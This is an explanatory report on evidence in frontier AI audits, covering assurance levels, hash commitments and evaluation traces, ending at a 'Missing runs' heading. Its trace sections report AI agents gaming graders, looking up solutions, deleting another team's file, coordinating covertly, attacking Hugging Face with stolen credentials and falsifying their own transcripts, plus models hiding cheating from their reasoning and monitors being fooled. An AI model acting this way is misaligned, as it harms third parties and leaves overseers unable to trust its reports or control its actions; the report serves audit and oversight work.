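# Evidence for AI Audits: Evaluation Traces, Capability Disclosures, Safety Cases and Training-Data Attestations

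## What an AI audit is and what counts as evidence

An AI audit is an independent check of what an AI company claims about its models, its safeguards and its own conduct. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train general-purpose models, test them for dangerous abilities, write up the results and decide whether to release the models, partly based on those results. Outsiders see little of that work. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that most third-party assessments still rely on public information and public products. Developers that do give assessors internal information usually do so under private contracts and keep considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of the findings. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found little evidence that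 outside checks extend beyond narrow technical questions, such as a model's skill at cyberattacks, to how the company as a whole manages risk.

In this report, the *developer* is the company that builds the model, and the *auditor* is the outside party that checks the developer's claims. A *claim* is a statement by the developer that can be true or false. An *attestation* is a signed claim; the signature makes someone answerable for the claim, but it still needs checking. A *record* is a trace, log or document made at the time of the event it describes. *Assurance* is the confidence that an audit gives to people who cannot check for themselves, and it comes in degrees. Brundage and colleagues distinguish verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or analyzes the properties of a system or a company. A frontier AI audit, as they define it,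 does both and judges the developer against its own policies, industry practice and laws such as California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act.

### From a claim to a conclusion

Nobody can test the claim "this model cannot help a novice build a weapon" as worded. "This model" might mean the network alone or the network together with the filters that block dangerous questions. "Help" needs a comparison, since a novice already has a search engine. "Cannot" covers every way anyone might use the model. The auditor starts by rewording the claim so that evidence could contradict it. One testable version is that novices using this model with its filters off complete the laboratory steps for making a virus no more often than novices with only the internet.

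Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran nearly that test in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience five tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content. The other 76 could use the internet but no chatbots. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions and no human guidance. Assessors judged success without knowing which group each participant was in. Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

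That result does not justify the word "cannot". With only nine completions in total, the success rate with models could plausibly have been anywhere from a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that model access multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The model users also got further on 21 of the 22 steps monitored. An auditor could fairly conclude that mid-2025 models did not greatly change how many novices finished this work in eight weeks, but probably helped them get somewhat further. That conclusion is much weaker than the original claim, and it applies only to those models, those tasks and that period.

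Models have improved since, and the claim has had to change. Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5, a 2026 model, as having "CB-1" capabilities, which concern the synthesis of existing chemical and biological weapons. According to the *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside analysis of the next version, this means Anthropic treats the model as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds. A developer that treats its model this way can no longer sign the opening claim about the model without safeguards. It can sign a claim about the model with safeguards, or one about a higher threshold, "CB-2", which concerns novel weapons and the rare expertise a well-resourced team would need to make them. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 stayed below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The trial with novices, however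 well run, has almost no bearing on the CB-2 claim, because the users, the task and the models are all different.

### Relevance, reliability and sufficiency

Financial auditors have formal rules for deciding when evidence supports a claim. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which countries adopt with local additions. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023), the Irish edition of the ISA on evidence, requires auditors to obtain evidence that is appropriate (relevant and reliable) and sufficient (enough in quantity).

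Relevance is the logical connection between the evidence and the claim, and it depends on which way the claim might be wrong. IAASA gives the example of a company's unpaid bills. An auditor who suspects that the company has overstated its debts can test the bills in the ledger. If the auditor suspects understatement, the relevant evidence is later payments and suppliers' statements, because the ledger doesn't show the missing bills. For dangerous capabilities, the concern is nearly always understatement. If a developer's published report covers twelve tests, rereading them can expose a misreported score but not a thirteenth test that went badly and was left out. To find that test, the auditor needs evidence from outside the report, such as computing logs or interviews with the people who ran the tests.

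Reliability depends on where evidence comes from and how the auditor got it. IAASA gives some rules of thumb:

- Evidence from independent sources outside the company is more reliable than evidence from inside it.
- Internal evidence gains reliability when the company has effective controls over how staff prepare and keep it.
- What the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than what the auditor hears about or infers.
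- Documents outrank spoken statements, and originals outrank copies.

The ranking depends on who could have altered the evidence before it reached the auditor, and whether they had a reason to. People who gain from a favorable verdict handle the company's file, and any of them can make a mistake, leave something out or change a figure. They never handle evidence that the auditor produces or receives directly from a third party.

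The ranking has exceptions. An independent source is of little use if it does not know the subject, which is why *AS 1105*, the American equivalent of ISA 500, treats evidence as more reliable when its source is knowledgeable as well as independent. (The standard is issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, or PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States.) A developer's own staff often know best how to draw out a model's full ability, which is called elicitation. An outside team that finds nothing in two weeks may therefore have weaker evidence than an inside team that finds something. A developer's admission also deserves more weight than its denial, because an admission runs against the developer's interest.

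Sufficiency refers to the quantity of evidence. An auditor needs more evidence when the risk is higher and less when the evidence is better. But IAASA warns that more evidence may not make up for poor quality. A thousand transcripts of a badly prompted model cannot replace one serious attempt to test it. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* objects, for example, that the risk determination relied heavily on what may have been fewer than ten human experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. It still agrees, on the public evidence, that the model probably stays below CB-2.

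The methods of a financial audit carry over to AI fairly directly. An auditor can inspect the records of a test, recalculate the score from them, run the test again, or write to an outside laboratory to confirm that it got the result the developer reports. Asking questions is also useful, but IAASA cautions that inquiry alone does not ordinarily provide enough evidence that there is no material misstatement.

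A document from outside the company is weaker evidence when the auditor receives it through the company. A new paragraph of AS 1105 addresses this problem and applies to fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025 (PCAOB, 2025). It requires auditors who receive outside information from the company in electronic form to find out where it came from and how the company handled it. They must also test whether the company changed it, or test the controls that would have prevented a change. An AI auditor faces the same problem when a developer supplies an outside tester's report as a PDF.

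ISA 500 is under revision. The IAASB (2026) published a draft on August 5, 2026, with comments due by December 15. The IAASB (2026) work plan schedules the final text for the last quarter of 2027. Auditors would have to "evaluate" the relevance and reliability of information, which today they need only "consider", according to Australia's standard-setter (AUASB, *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response*, 2026). The draft divides reliability into accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. It treats information as evidence only after an auditor has applied a procedure to it, so a safety report that nobody has checked would not yet count. The new rules would take effect about 18 months after approval, or in 2029 on this timetable.

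### Why a signed statement does not suffice alone

Auditors of company accounts ask management for signed statements, called written representations. Under Ireland's edition of ISA 580, IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 580* (2018), these are necessary evidence but are not sufficient on their own for any of the matters they deal with. Even a reliable written representation does not reduce the other evidence the auditor has to collect.

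IAASA gives several reasons for requiring written representations from management, even though they prove little. Some facts have no other source. For example, an auditor cannot conclude that management has handed over all the relevant information without asking whether it has. Having to write a statement down can also make managers think harder about whether it is true. A refusal to sign is informative too. If management will not confirm that it met its basic responsibilities, or if the auditor seriously doubts management's integrity, the auditor must decline to give any opinion on the accounts. When a representation conflicts with other evidence, the auditor has to investigate, and an unresolved conflict casts doubt on everything else that management has provided.

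An AI developer's attestation, such as "no medical records were used in training", is in effect a written representation, and the auditor should treat it as one. The auditor should get it from someone who is responsible for the matter and knows about it, compare it with the records, and take a refusal to provide it seriously. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose that auditors draw an adverse inference when a developer withholds access without adequate justification.

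### The four AI Assurance Levels

How much of a developer's account an auditor can verify depends on access, time and money. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers of an audit how much its conclusion still relies on trust. Each level adds to the access given at the level before. The costs and dates below are their estimates from January 2026.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor cannot detect | Cost and readiness |
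|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited (weeks to a few months) | Queries to several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; its written-out reasoning; an organization chart; written representations; attestations about training | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems or training runs; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000; feasible now |
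| AAL-2, moderate (months at least) | Partial access to the internals of key systems; samples of training and testing logs; computing records; safety cases; parts of the training data; interviews across the company | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results; basic security failures | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more; early to mid-2026 |
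| AAL-3, high (several years) | Full access to all models and training data; detailed computing accounts; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting; undisclosed major training runs; material misstatements | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties; tampering in the hardware supply chain | Several million dollars a year; possibly early 2027 |
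| AAL-4, very high (continuous) | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; signed reports from the chips themselves; short-notice inspections; several independent audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs and systems with their safeguards removed | Evasion methods that are new to the designers of the checks; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year; possibly late 2027 |

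At AAL-1 the auditor takes the developer's statements, including its attestations about training, largely at face value. If a developer claims that its model is harmless in biology because it removed dangerous papers from the training data, an AAL-1 auditor can test the model and report its responses, but can only repeat the claim that the papers were removed. ISA 580 does not accept a representation as sufficient evidence on its own. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other fields would not call this an audit, but they include it because it improves on self-assessment and auditors can do it today. A typical AAL-1 finding is narrow, for example that the auditor found no evidence of a certain ability in three weeks of testing through the developer's interface.

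At AAL-2, the auditor begins to rely mainly on direct evidence. The auditor reruns a sample of the developer's internal tests, reads the records of release decisions and checks that the model under examination is the one that customers use. The auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that nobody is actively lying. An AAL-3 audit mostly drops the assumption that nobody is lying, and someone other than the audited company must pay for it. Even so, Brundage and colleagues expect that a very skeptical party would not rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes are very high. AAL-4, which is meant for such a party, borrows from the verification of arms control treaties. One use they suggest is checking an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

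Even with deeper access to one model, an audit can reach a correct conclusion about that model that does not hold for the whole company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. For example, a developer may have a public model with good filters and an internal research version with none, so a favorable finding about the public model gives outsiders little information about the risk from the internal one. The higher levels therefore widen the audit from a single system to the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

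Brundage and colleagues attach "very high uncertainty" to their cost estimates, and they made the dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 conditional on significant investment starting soon. Several of them work for organizations that test AI models or certify products, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, and so have a stake in auditing becoming normal. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced.

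Later in 2026, outside review of the weapons claim did not meet even the minimum standard for an audit. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* reports that Anthropic gave outside testers a near-final version of the model to examine for some other risks, such as autonomy, but disclosed no outside assessment of its chemical and biological abilities. The reviewers had only the published evidence, which is less than an AAL-1 auditor would get.

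### Hashes and commitments

The higher levels depend on records that nobody can change without detection. The basic tool for this is the cryptographic hash, a short string that a public formula computes from a file. SHA-256, a widely used formula, produces 64 characters for a file of any size. The hash of a file that contains only the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and changing the word to "Hello" changes the beginning to 185f8db3. The same file gives the same hash on every computer, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with a matching hash.

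A developer can use a hash as a commitment to a file's contents before revealing them. Suppose that in March a developer lists the datasets it will train on, hashes the list and sends the auditor only the 64-character hash, keeping the list secret. In September the developer shows the auditor the list, and the auditor hashes it and compares the two hashes. If anyone has removed even one dataset name since March, they will not match. When a file's contents are easy to guess, the hash alone does not keep them secret. If the file holds only a whole-number test score from 0 to 100, for example, anyone who has the hash can try all 101 scores to find the one that matches. To prevent this, the developer adds a long random string to the file before hashing it, and reveals that string along with the score.

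Hashes can also protect a running log. If each new entry includes the hash of the entry before it, changing an old entry changes every hash after it, so an auditor who holds a copy of the latest hash can detect the change.

If the hashes match, an auditor can rely on a digital copy as much as on the original, but the match doesn't show that the contents are true. A developer can commit to a false list in March and reveal the same list in September, and the hashes will still match. A commitment also offers no protection if the developer makes it after learning what it would like to hide.

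### The main inputs to an AI audit

Some of the inputs below record events, while others estimate a risk and need a different kind of check.

| Input | Claim it bears on | Who produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation (signed statement) | Any claim, and especially "we have shown you everything" | The developer's responsible managers |
| Evaluation trace (full record of one test run) | The test took place as described, and the model did what the developer reports | The testing software of the developer or an outside tester |
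| Capability disclosure (account of what a model can do) | The model can or cannot perform a certain dangerous task | The developer |
| Safety case (structured argument from evidence) | The system is safe enough for a stated use | The developer |
| Data papers, such as licenses, source lists and filtering logs | Certain data went into training, or stayed out | The developer and its data suppliers |
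| Tests of the model for signs of its training data | The model did or did not train on a certain text | The auditor or outside researchers |
| Training logs, saved versions of the model and commitments | The developer trained this model on this data in this way | The developer, while training runs |
| Hardware attestation (signed report from a chip of what it has loaded) | The model that the auditor tested is the one that users get | Chips in the data center |
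| Decision records and staff interviews | The developer followed its own rules before release | The developer's staff and the auditor |

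## Evaluation traces and how they can mislead

Most tests of dangerous abilities now use agents, meaning AI models that act through tools such as a command line or a web browser. Testing software gives the agent a task, carries out the commands it writes, returns the results and repeats until the agent submits an answer or runs out of budget. An evaluation trace is the full record of one run. A published score summarizes hundreds or thousands of traces in one number, and an auditor who doubts that number has to check the traces themselves.

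### What a complete trace holds

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what investigators need in order to work out why an agent caused harm. An auditor of test results needs much the same material, plus the task list and the output of the scorer, the program that grades each run.

| Part of the trace | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Model version | Developers test several versions before a release, and the score may belong to another one |
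| System prompt (standing instructions that come before the task) | It may contain hints, or rules that the agent went on to break |
| Tools and their versions | They determine what the agent could do, including whether it could reach the internet |
| Sampling settings (how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words) | Nobody can repeat the run under the same conditions without them |
| Task set | A score means little if someone dropped the tasks that went badly |
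| Token budget (the limit on how much text the model may process) | A tight budget can make a capable model fail |
| Every message and tool call, with the results | They show how the agent reached its answer |
| Reasoning text (what the model writes to itself while working) | It may reveal a plan that the actions alone leave unclear |
| Errors | They separate a model that failed from a test that broke |
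| Scorer output | It shows what the scorer checked as well as its verdict |

Ezell and colleagues also propose separate logs for the scaffolding, the code that connects a model to its tools. For example, a coding agent may fail to fix a bug because it never saw all the error messages. They would store timestamps and identifiers with the logs and record each tool's state before, during and after use. They accept that complete logs of ordinary customer traffic will expire after some default period. If a developer lets its test logs expire the same way, they may be gone when an auditor arrives a year later.

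Testing teams store all this in various formats. Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), writes one log file per evaluation. The file records the task, model, settings, overall results and token counts, along with the messages, tool calls, errors and score for each attempt. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has released an open-source platform called Hawk for larger-scale work, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). A shared format makes traces easier to read and compare, but it doesn't prevent someone with access to the file from editing it.

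### From a bare score to an environment that runs

An auditor who has only the score can check whether it is possible. If a test has 40 tasks and the model gets one try at each, every possible score is a multiple of 2.5%. A reported 61% then means the developer allowed several tries, left out some tasks or made a mistake.

With results for each task, the auditor can also recompute the average, look for missing tasks and ask why weak models passed a task that was supposed to be hard. In late 2025 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its old test logs for cheating. On one test of software exploitation, several models had solved the same few tasks in ways the designers had not intended, which suggests a loophole in those tasks.

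A task result doesn't show whether the model passed honestly or cheated. One of the exploitation tasks required the model to use a particular flaw to make a server hang. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, instead flooded the server with data until it stopped responding. The scorer checked only whether the server had stopped, so it recorded a pass. The transcript, the part of the trace that holds the messages and actions, shows what happened. A transcript is less useful for judging a failure, because it may not show whether the model lacked the ability, lacked the budget or didn't try.

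With a working copy of the test environment, the auditor can change one thing and run the test again. Cutting off the internet shows how much of the score depended on looking things up. Running a known solution shows whether anyone could have passed. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a hacking test that had no solution because staff had misconfigured it. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to get at AISI's own systems, and set off a security alert. Someone who saw only the failing score would have concluded that the model lacked skill.

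Repeating a run requires the same model version, scaffolding and settings, so Ezell and colleagues ask developers to set up secure access programs for investigators. Even then, two runs rarely match word for word, because models choose their words partly at random and websites change. The auditor therefore has to compare success rates over many runs.

### Cheating behind a passing score

CAISI sorts cheating in evaluations into two kinds. In solution contamination, the agent gets information that the designer meant to withhold. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 downloaded a published walkthrough of a hacking exercise and submitted the answer it found there. In grader gaming, the agent satisfies the scorer without doing the task. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini was supposed to fix a bug that made a check in the code fail, but it switched off the check instead.

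Successful cheating looked rare at that time. CAISI found three such runs by GPT-5 on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, and five tasks out of 498 on which o4-mini had gamed the tests of a software-repair benchmark. Later audits found far more. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 frontier models 23 cybersecurity tasks, once under each of three prompts, and had all 1,518 traces audited. Under the ordinary prompt, the models passed about 210 of 506 runs (41.5%), but about 78 of those passes involved cheating, so the honest pass rate was only 26.1%. Some models' scores were up to five times too high, although the figures for any one model are rough because each had only 23 runs per prompt.

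Kouremetis contrasts his 37.1% with earlier estimates of 0.3% and 3.4%. Different definitions explain part of the gap, since the 0.3% is a share of all logs, while the 3.4% and 37.1% are shares of successful runs. The earlier audits also covered other models and used other detection methods, so an auditor cannot tell from these figures how much of the increase comes from the models themselves. The effect of the prompt is clearer. A strict warning that listed forbidden behaviors and threatened automatic failure cut what Kouremetis calls cheat propensity from 33.0% to 8.5%, although eight models still produced cheated passes under it and four models cheated more. An auditor who compares two scores without comparing the system prompts could mistake the effect of different wording for a change in the model.

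Software tests have the same problem. In June 2026 the coding company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on a software-repair benchmark. The auditor judged that the model had retrieved a known solution in 63% of the successful runs, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026).

METR found cheating in AI companies' internal models too. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning text. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to finish it, and that some apparently successful runs on long tasks resulted from cheating. Rogero cites the report's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of MirrorCode,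 a test in which agents rebuild a program without seeing its source code. That percentage is a share of all attempts, many of which fail, so it can't be compared with Kouremetis's share of passes.

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its standard set of software tasks. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had run on that setup, and Rogero reports that METR decided the results did not robustly measure what the model could do. Throwing out the cheated runs would not have solved the problem. Counting them as passes overstates the model's ability. Counting them as failures may understate it, since the model might also have been able to complete those tasks without cheating, and understating a dangerous ability is worse than overstating it.

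The newest figures come from *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures how often 20 models cheat as agents on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. In one scenario, an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using. Gray Swan designed the scenarios itself and counts cheating as a share of all runs, so auditors cannot use its rates to correct capability scores from other tests, but they can use them to decide which models' passing scores to check most closely. Auditors still need to read the traces of models with low rates, because a model that cheats in 1% of ordinary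 tasks may cheat much more on tasks it cannot otherwise solve.

### Reading thousands of traces

Large evaluations produce more text than any team can read, and the obvious response is to take a sample. Suppose that a share *p* of the traces contains some fault and that the auditor draws *n* traces at random. Each draw misses the fault with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance of seeing at least one faulty trace is

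1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one trace with a given fault, an auditor needs to read 42 random traces if the fault affects 7% of them, 299 if it affects 1% and 2,995 if it affects 0.1%. The number needed is roughly three divided by the fraction of traces affected. An auditor who reads 299 random traces and finds none with the fault can be fairly confident that it affects less than about 1% of the full set. Even then, a set of 10,000 could contain about 100 faulty traces.

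The formula applies when the auditor draws traces individually from the whole set. Auditors may prefer to take whole batches, such as everything from one afternoon, because batches are easier to request. But cheating can spread within a batch. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports that when agents were linked in networks of 256, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, against 2% of the others. If 1,000 traces are divided into 100 batches of ten and all ten faulty traces are in one batch, an auditor who draws 300 traces individually has a 97% chance of finding at least one faulty trace, while an auditor who reads the same number in 30 whole batches has a 30% chance.

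It also assumes that the reader notices the fault in every faulty trace. If the reader catches only half of them, the effective *p* halves, and the sample needed for a 1% fault grows from 299 traces to 598. Reading more traces helps only if the misses are random, because a reader that never recognizes a certain kind of cheating will miss it in every trace.

AI models increasingly review evaluation traces. CAISI built an AI tool to search its old logs and had people confirm every case of successful cheating that it reported. AISI ran an AI monitor over its cybersecurity traces, revised it several times to reduce false alarms, and tested it on cases of cheating that staff had already found by hand. Both organizations warn that their tools can miss cases, and AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds. AISI also manually reviews transcripts for the capability results it publishes.

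False alarms also take time to check. If 13 of 1,300 traces are faulty, an AI reader that wrongly flags 2% of the sound traces produces about 26 false alarms, twice the number of faulty traces. Auditors should therefore measure both kinds of error before relying on an AI reader, for example by mixing in traces with known faults and having people read a random sample of the traces it passed.

AI readers make new kinds of study possible. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) and the team behind Docent, a tool for analyzing agent transcripts, studied 8,600 sessions of real coding work. Severe misreporting of success appeared in around 2% of sessions, and severe evasion of monitoring also appeared in around 2%. In one session, the agent said it had converted a set of tests, but its reasoning mentioned that it had removed one that was failing. A customer who read only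 the closing summary would have believed the job was complete.

### The METR and Redwood investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, examine the records on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings and documents in unusual detail how traces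 can fail as evidence.

The investigators received, in stages, about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. On the first visit, at the end of July, OpenAI supplied about 80 selected transcripts and then, at the investigators' request, some 200 more. OpenAI had found them by searching for signs of the break-in. To see how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 random messages and tried to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of agent activity.

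OpenAI invited the investigators back for a third visit in mid-August. It supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message channel. The investigators already had some of them. They traced 93 of 100 new random messages to the exact action that produced them and six more to a particular agent. They concluded that they now had a bit over 90% of the activity on that channel, and that the rest had disappeared when transcripts broke off early or a machine reset itself.

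The investigators learned only when they went back for data a third time that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained entries that did not match what the agent had done. The agents expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject any success they had reached by a forbidden route, but OpenAI had not set up such a check. All the falsifications that the investigators found were small, obvious trials, and they saw no sign that any agent had managed to rewrite earlier entries. However, they could not rule out more skillful falsification, which would be harder to find.

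A random sample of 42 transcripts would probably have included one of the 96 cases, but it is less certain that the reader would have noticed it. AI readers searching for deception had earlier missed all the falsifications. The search that found the 96 missed several others, including one by the agent that had set up the message channel.

The investigators had little choice but to use AI readers. They had six days on site and used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI, mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol. The readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators did not have time to absorb much of it for three of the twelve searches. One reader left out a large amount of data when it drew a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. When METR first searched for who wrote the fifteen messages about the attack, it found three authors,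 while a more thorough search by OpenAI found six in the same transcripts.

GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-looking description. The AI reader's summary did not make the deception clear. A second reader suggested that the first was, if anything, too harsh, because other agents had approved the action. Sol was also a poor choice of reader because it was not independent, as about 5% of the agents in the incident were copies of it. The investigators saw no evidence that Sol lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

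OpenAI had meanwhile shut down and encrypted the research model behind the other 95% of the agents, so nobody could run it again to see under what conditions it misbehaved. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR's requests in July included the ability to run the models involved, complete transcripts or environments, and interviews with staff. OpenAI provided the interviews and, eventually, nearly complete transcripts for the period in question. It kept the right to remove non-public information from the published report.

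Hugging Face had reconstructed the same attack from a log of more than 17,000 events on its own systems, as described in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16. In hours rather than the usual days, AI agents read the log and produced a timeline, a list of the stolen credentials and an estimate of the real damage. The first models Hugging Face tried, through commercial services, refused to process the attack material, so it switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own machines. METR's team ran into similar blocks until OpenAI lifted them. Auditors of dangerous capabilities should arrange in advance to use a model that will process dangerous material.

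Each set of records contained information that the other lacked. Hugging Face's log showed what the intruder had done on its servers, but on July 16 the company did not know which model was responsible and could not read the agents' reasoning. METR's team, which had the reasoning text, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. In the weeks after the attack, The Decoder and others had described it as an attempt to steal test solutions. The two sets of records agree where they overlap. Hugging Face reports that it cut off the intruder on July 13, and the transcripts show the agents losing access at that time.

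Such agreement is good evidence only if the two parties work separately. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to the fuller, 23-page account that Hugging Face published at the end of July. A match with the July 16 disclosure gives an auditor stronger evidence, because that document came out five days before OpenAI revealed that its models were involved.

### Whether reasoning text gives the real reasons

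A model produces its reasoning text word by word, just as it produces an answer, and the text is not guaranteed to describe what led to the model's action. Ezell and colleagues make this caveat even though they want developers to keep the text.

Studies of cheating show that a model's written reasoning does not always reveal it. A benchmark study by Kunvar Thaman, which Rogero cites, found no explicit rationale in the reasoning text for 28% of cheating episodes. In the other 72%, the rationale often presented the shortcut as legitimate problem-solving. AISI also found that models often cheated without reasoning about it in writing. Claude Opus 4.7, which controls how much it writes before each action, rarely wrote anything about the specific step that AISI classed as cheating. Other models considered in writing whether a step would be cheating, and then took it. Asking models about it afterwards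 helped little, because they did not reliably admit to the behavior and called it wrong less than half the time.

METR is more optimistic. In its work for the *Frontier Risk Report*, it concluded that the leading models of early 2026 needed written reasoning for hard tasks, which makes it likely that monitoring the text will work. Part of the argument is that the way these models are built prevents them from carrying out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing things down. METR also had a researcher work inside Anthropic, play the role of a misbehaving AI and try to get past the company's monitoring. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but would have been caught almost at once if the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

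These findings conflict less than they appear to. A model can look up an answer online without planning, so its reasoning text may show no sign of the lookup. A scheme with many steps, in which the model must keep track of who might be watching, is much harder to carry out without writing out the reasoning. Reasoning text with no sign of misconduct is therefore stronger evidence against elaborate deception than against a simple shortcut.

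The Hugging Face incident supports this view. The agents put a lot of effort into falsifying their recorded actions but almost none into disguising their reasoning, and a search for disguised reasoning found none. Their reasoning text sometimes stated that a falsification had worked. METR is not certain why, but it raises the possibility that the models had never learned to expect a penalty for what they wrote there, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on reasoning text.

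Different training could remove that advantage. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that penalizing models for writing about cheating can teach them to cheat without writing about it. An auditor should ask the developer whether it has rewarded or punished reasoning text in training, and treat the answer as an attestation. The auditor also needs the raw reasoning text. AISI excluded GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 from its analysis of reasoning because it lacked full access to their reasoning text.

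An admission of cheating in the reasoning text is good evidence that the model cheated, particularly if its actions fit the admission. The auditor still has to read the actions when there is no admission, because its absence is weak evidence of honesty.

### Protecting the record

An agent should not be able to write to its own record. In the July incident, agents edited log files accessible inside their test machines. These edits did not affect the transcripts that METR's team read, because OpenAI's systems recorded those elsewhere. The falsified entries still reached the transcripts because they were already false when the recorder received them. A second recorder that monitors the test machine from outside, for example by logging its network traffic, gives the auditor something to compare with the agent's version. This fails if the agent also breaks into the second recorder, which is a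 realistic worry with agents that gained administrator rights over part of OpenAI's infrastructure.

An append-only log protects entries after someone has written them. The software may add entries to such a log but never change or delete any, and a chain of hashes, *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, makes a violation visible:

*h*ᵢ = SHA-256(*h*ᵢ₋₁ followed by entry *i*).

In a hash-chained log of 10,000 entries, a change to entry 4,000 alters its hash and the 6,000 that follow. A developer that holds the only copy could still change the log undetected, because a computer can recalculate those 6,001 hashes in a moment. To prevent this, the developer has to send the latest hash to the auditor at regular intervals. If it does so every hour, nobody can rewrite anything more than an hour old without producing a mismatch with the auditor's hashes.

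In METR's investigation, such a log would have settled whether agents had altered their messages before OpenAI copied them on July 20. The agents had the necessary rights by July 19, and METR thought it unlikely that they had altered the messages but could not rule it out. Hashes deposited before July 19 would have answered the question for all earlier messages, though they would not have exposed the falsified transcript entries.

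To find missing entries, or entries that were false from the start, the auditor compares the traces with records that other systems made for other purposes. METR did this when it traced messages to their authors. In another example, the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, so the investigators estimated when each action took place from moments when an agent had happened to see a clock. They then asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions. The estimates were mostly accurate to within a few minutes, but could be off by hours where an agent had rarely seen a clock.

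Token counts allow a similar check on a whole evaluation. The servers that run a model count the tokens they process. If they logged 500 million tokens for the testing team in one week and the traces from that week add up to 300 million, the developer has to account for the other 200 million. They may come from crashed runs and debugging, or from tests that the developer would prefer not to show. The check works only if the developer hands over accurate server records and the testing team used no other account.

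### Missing runs

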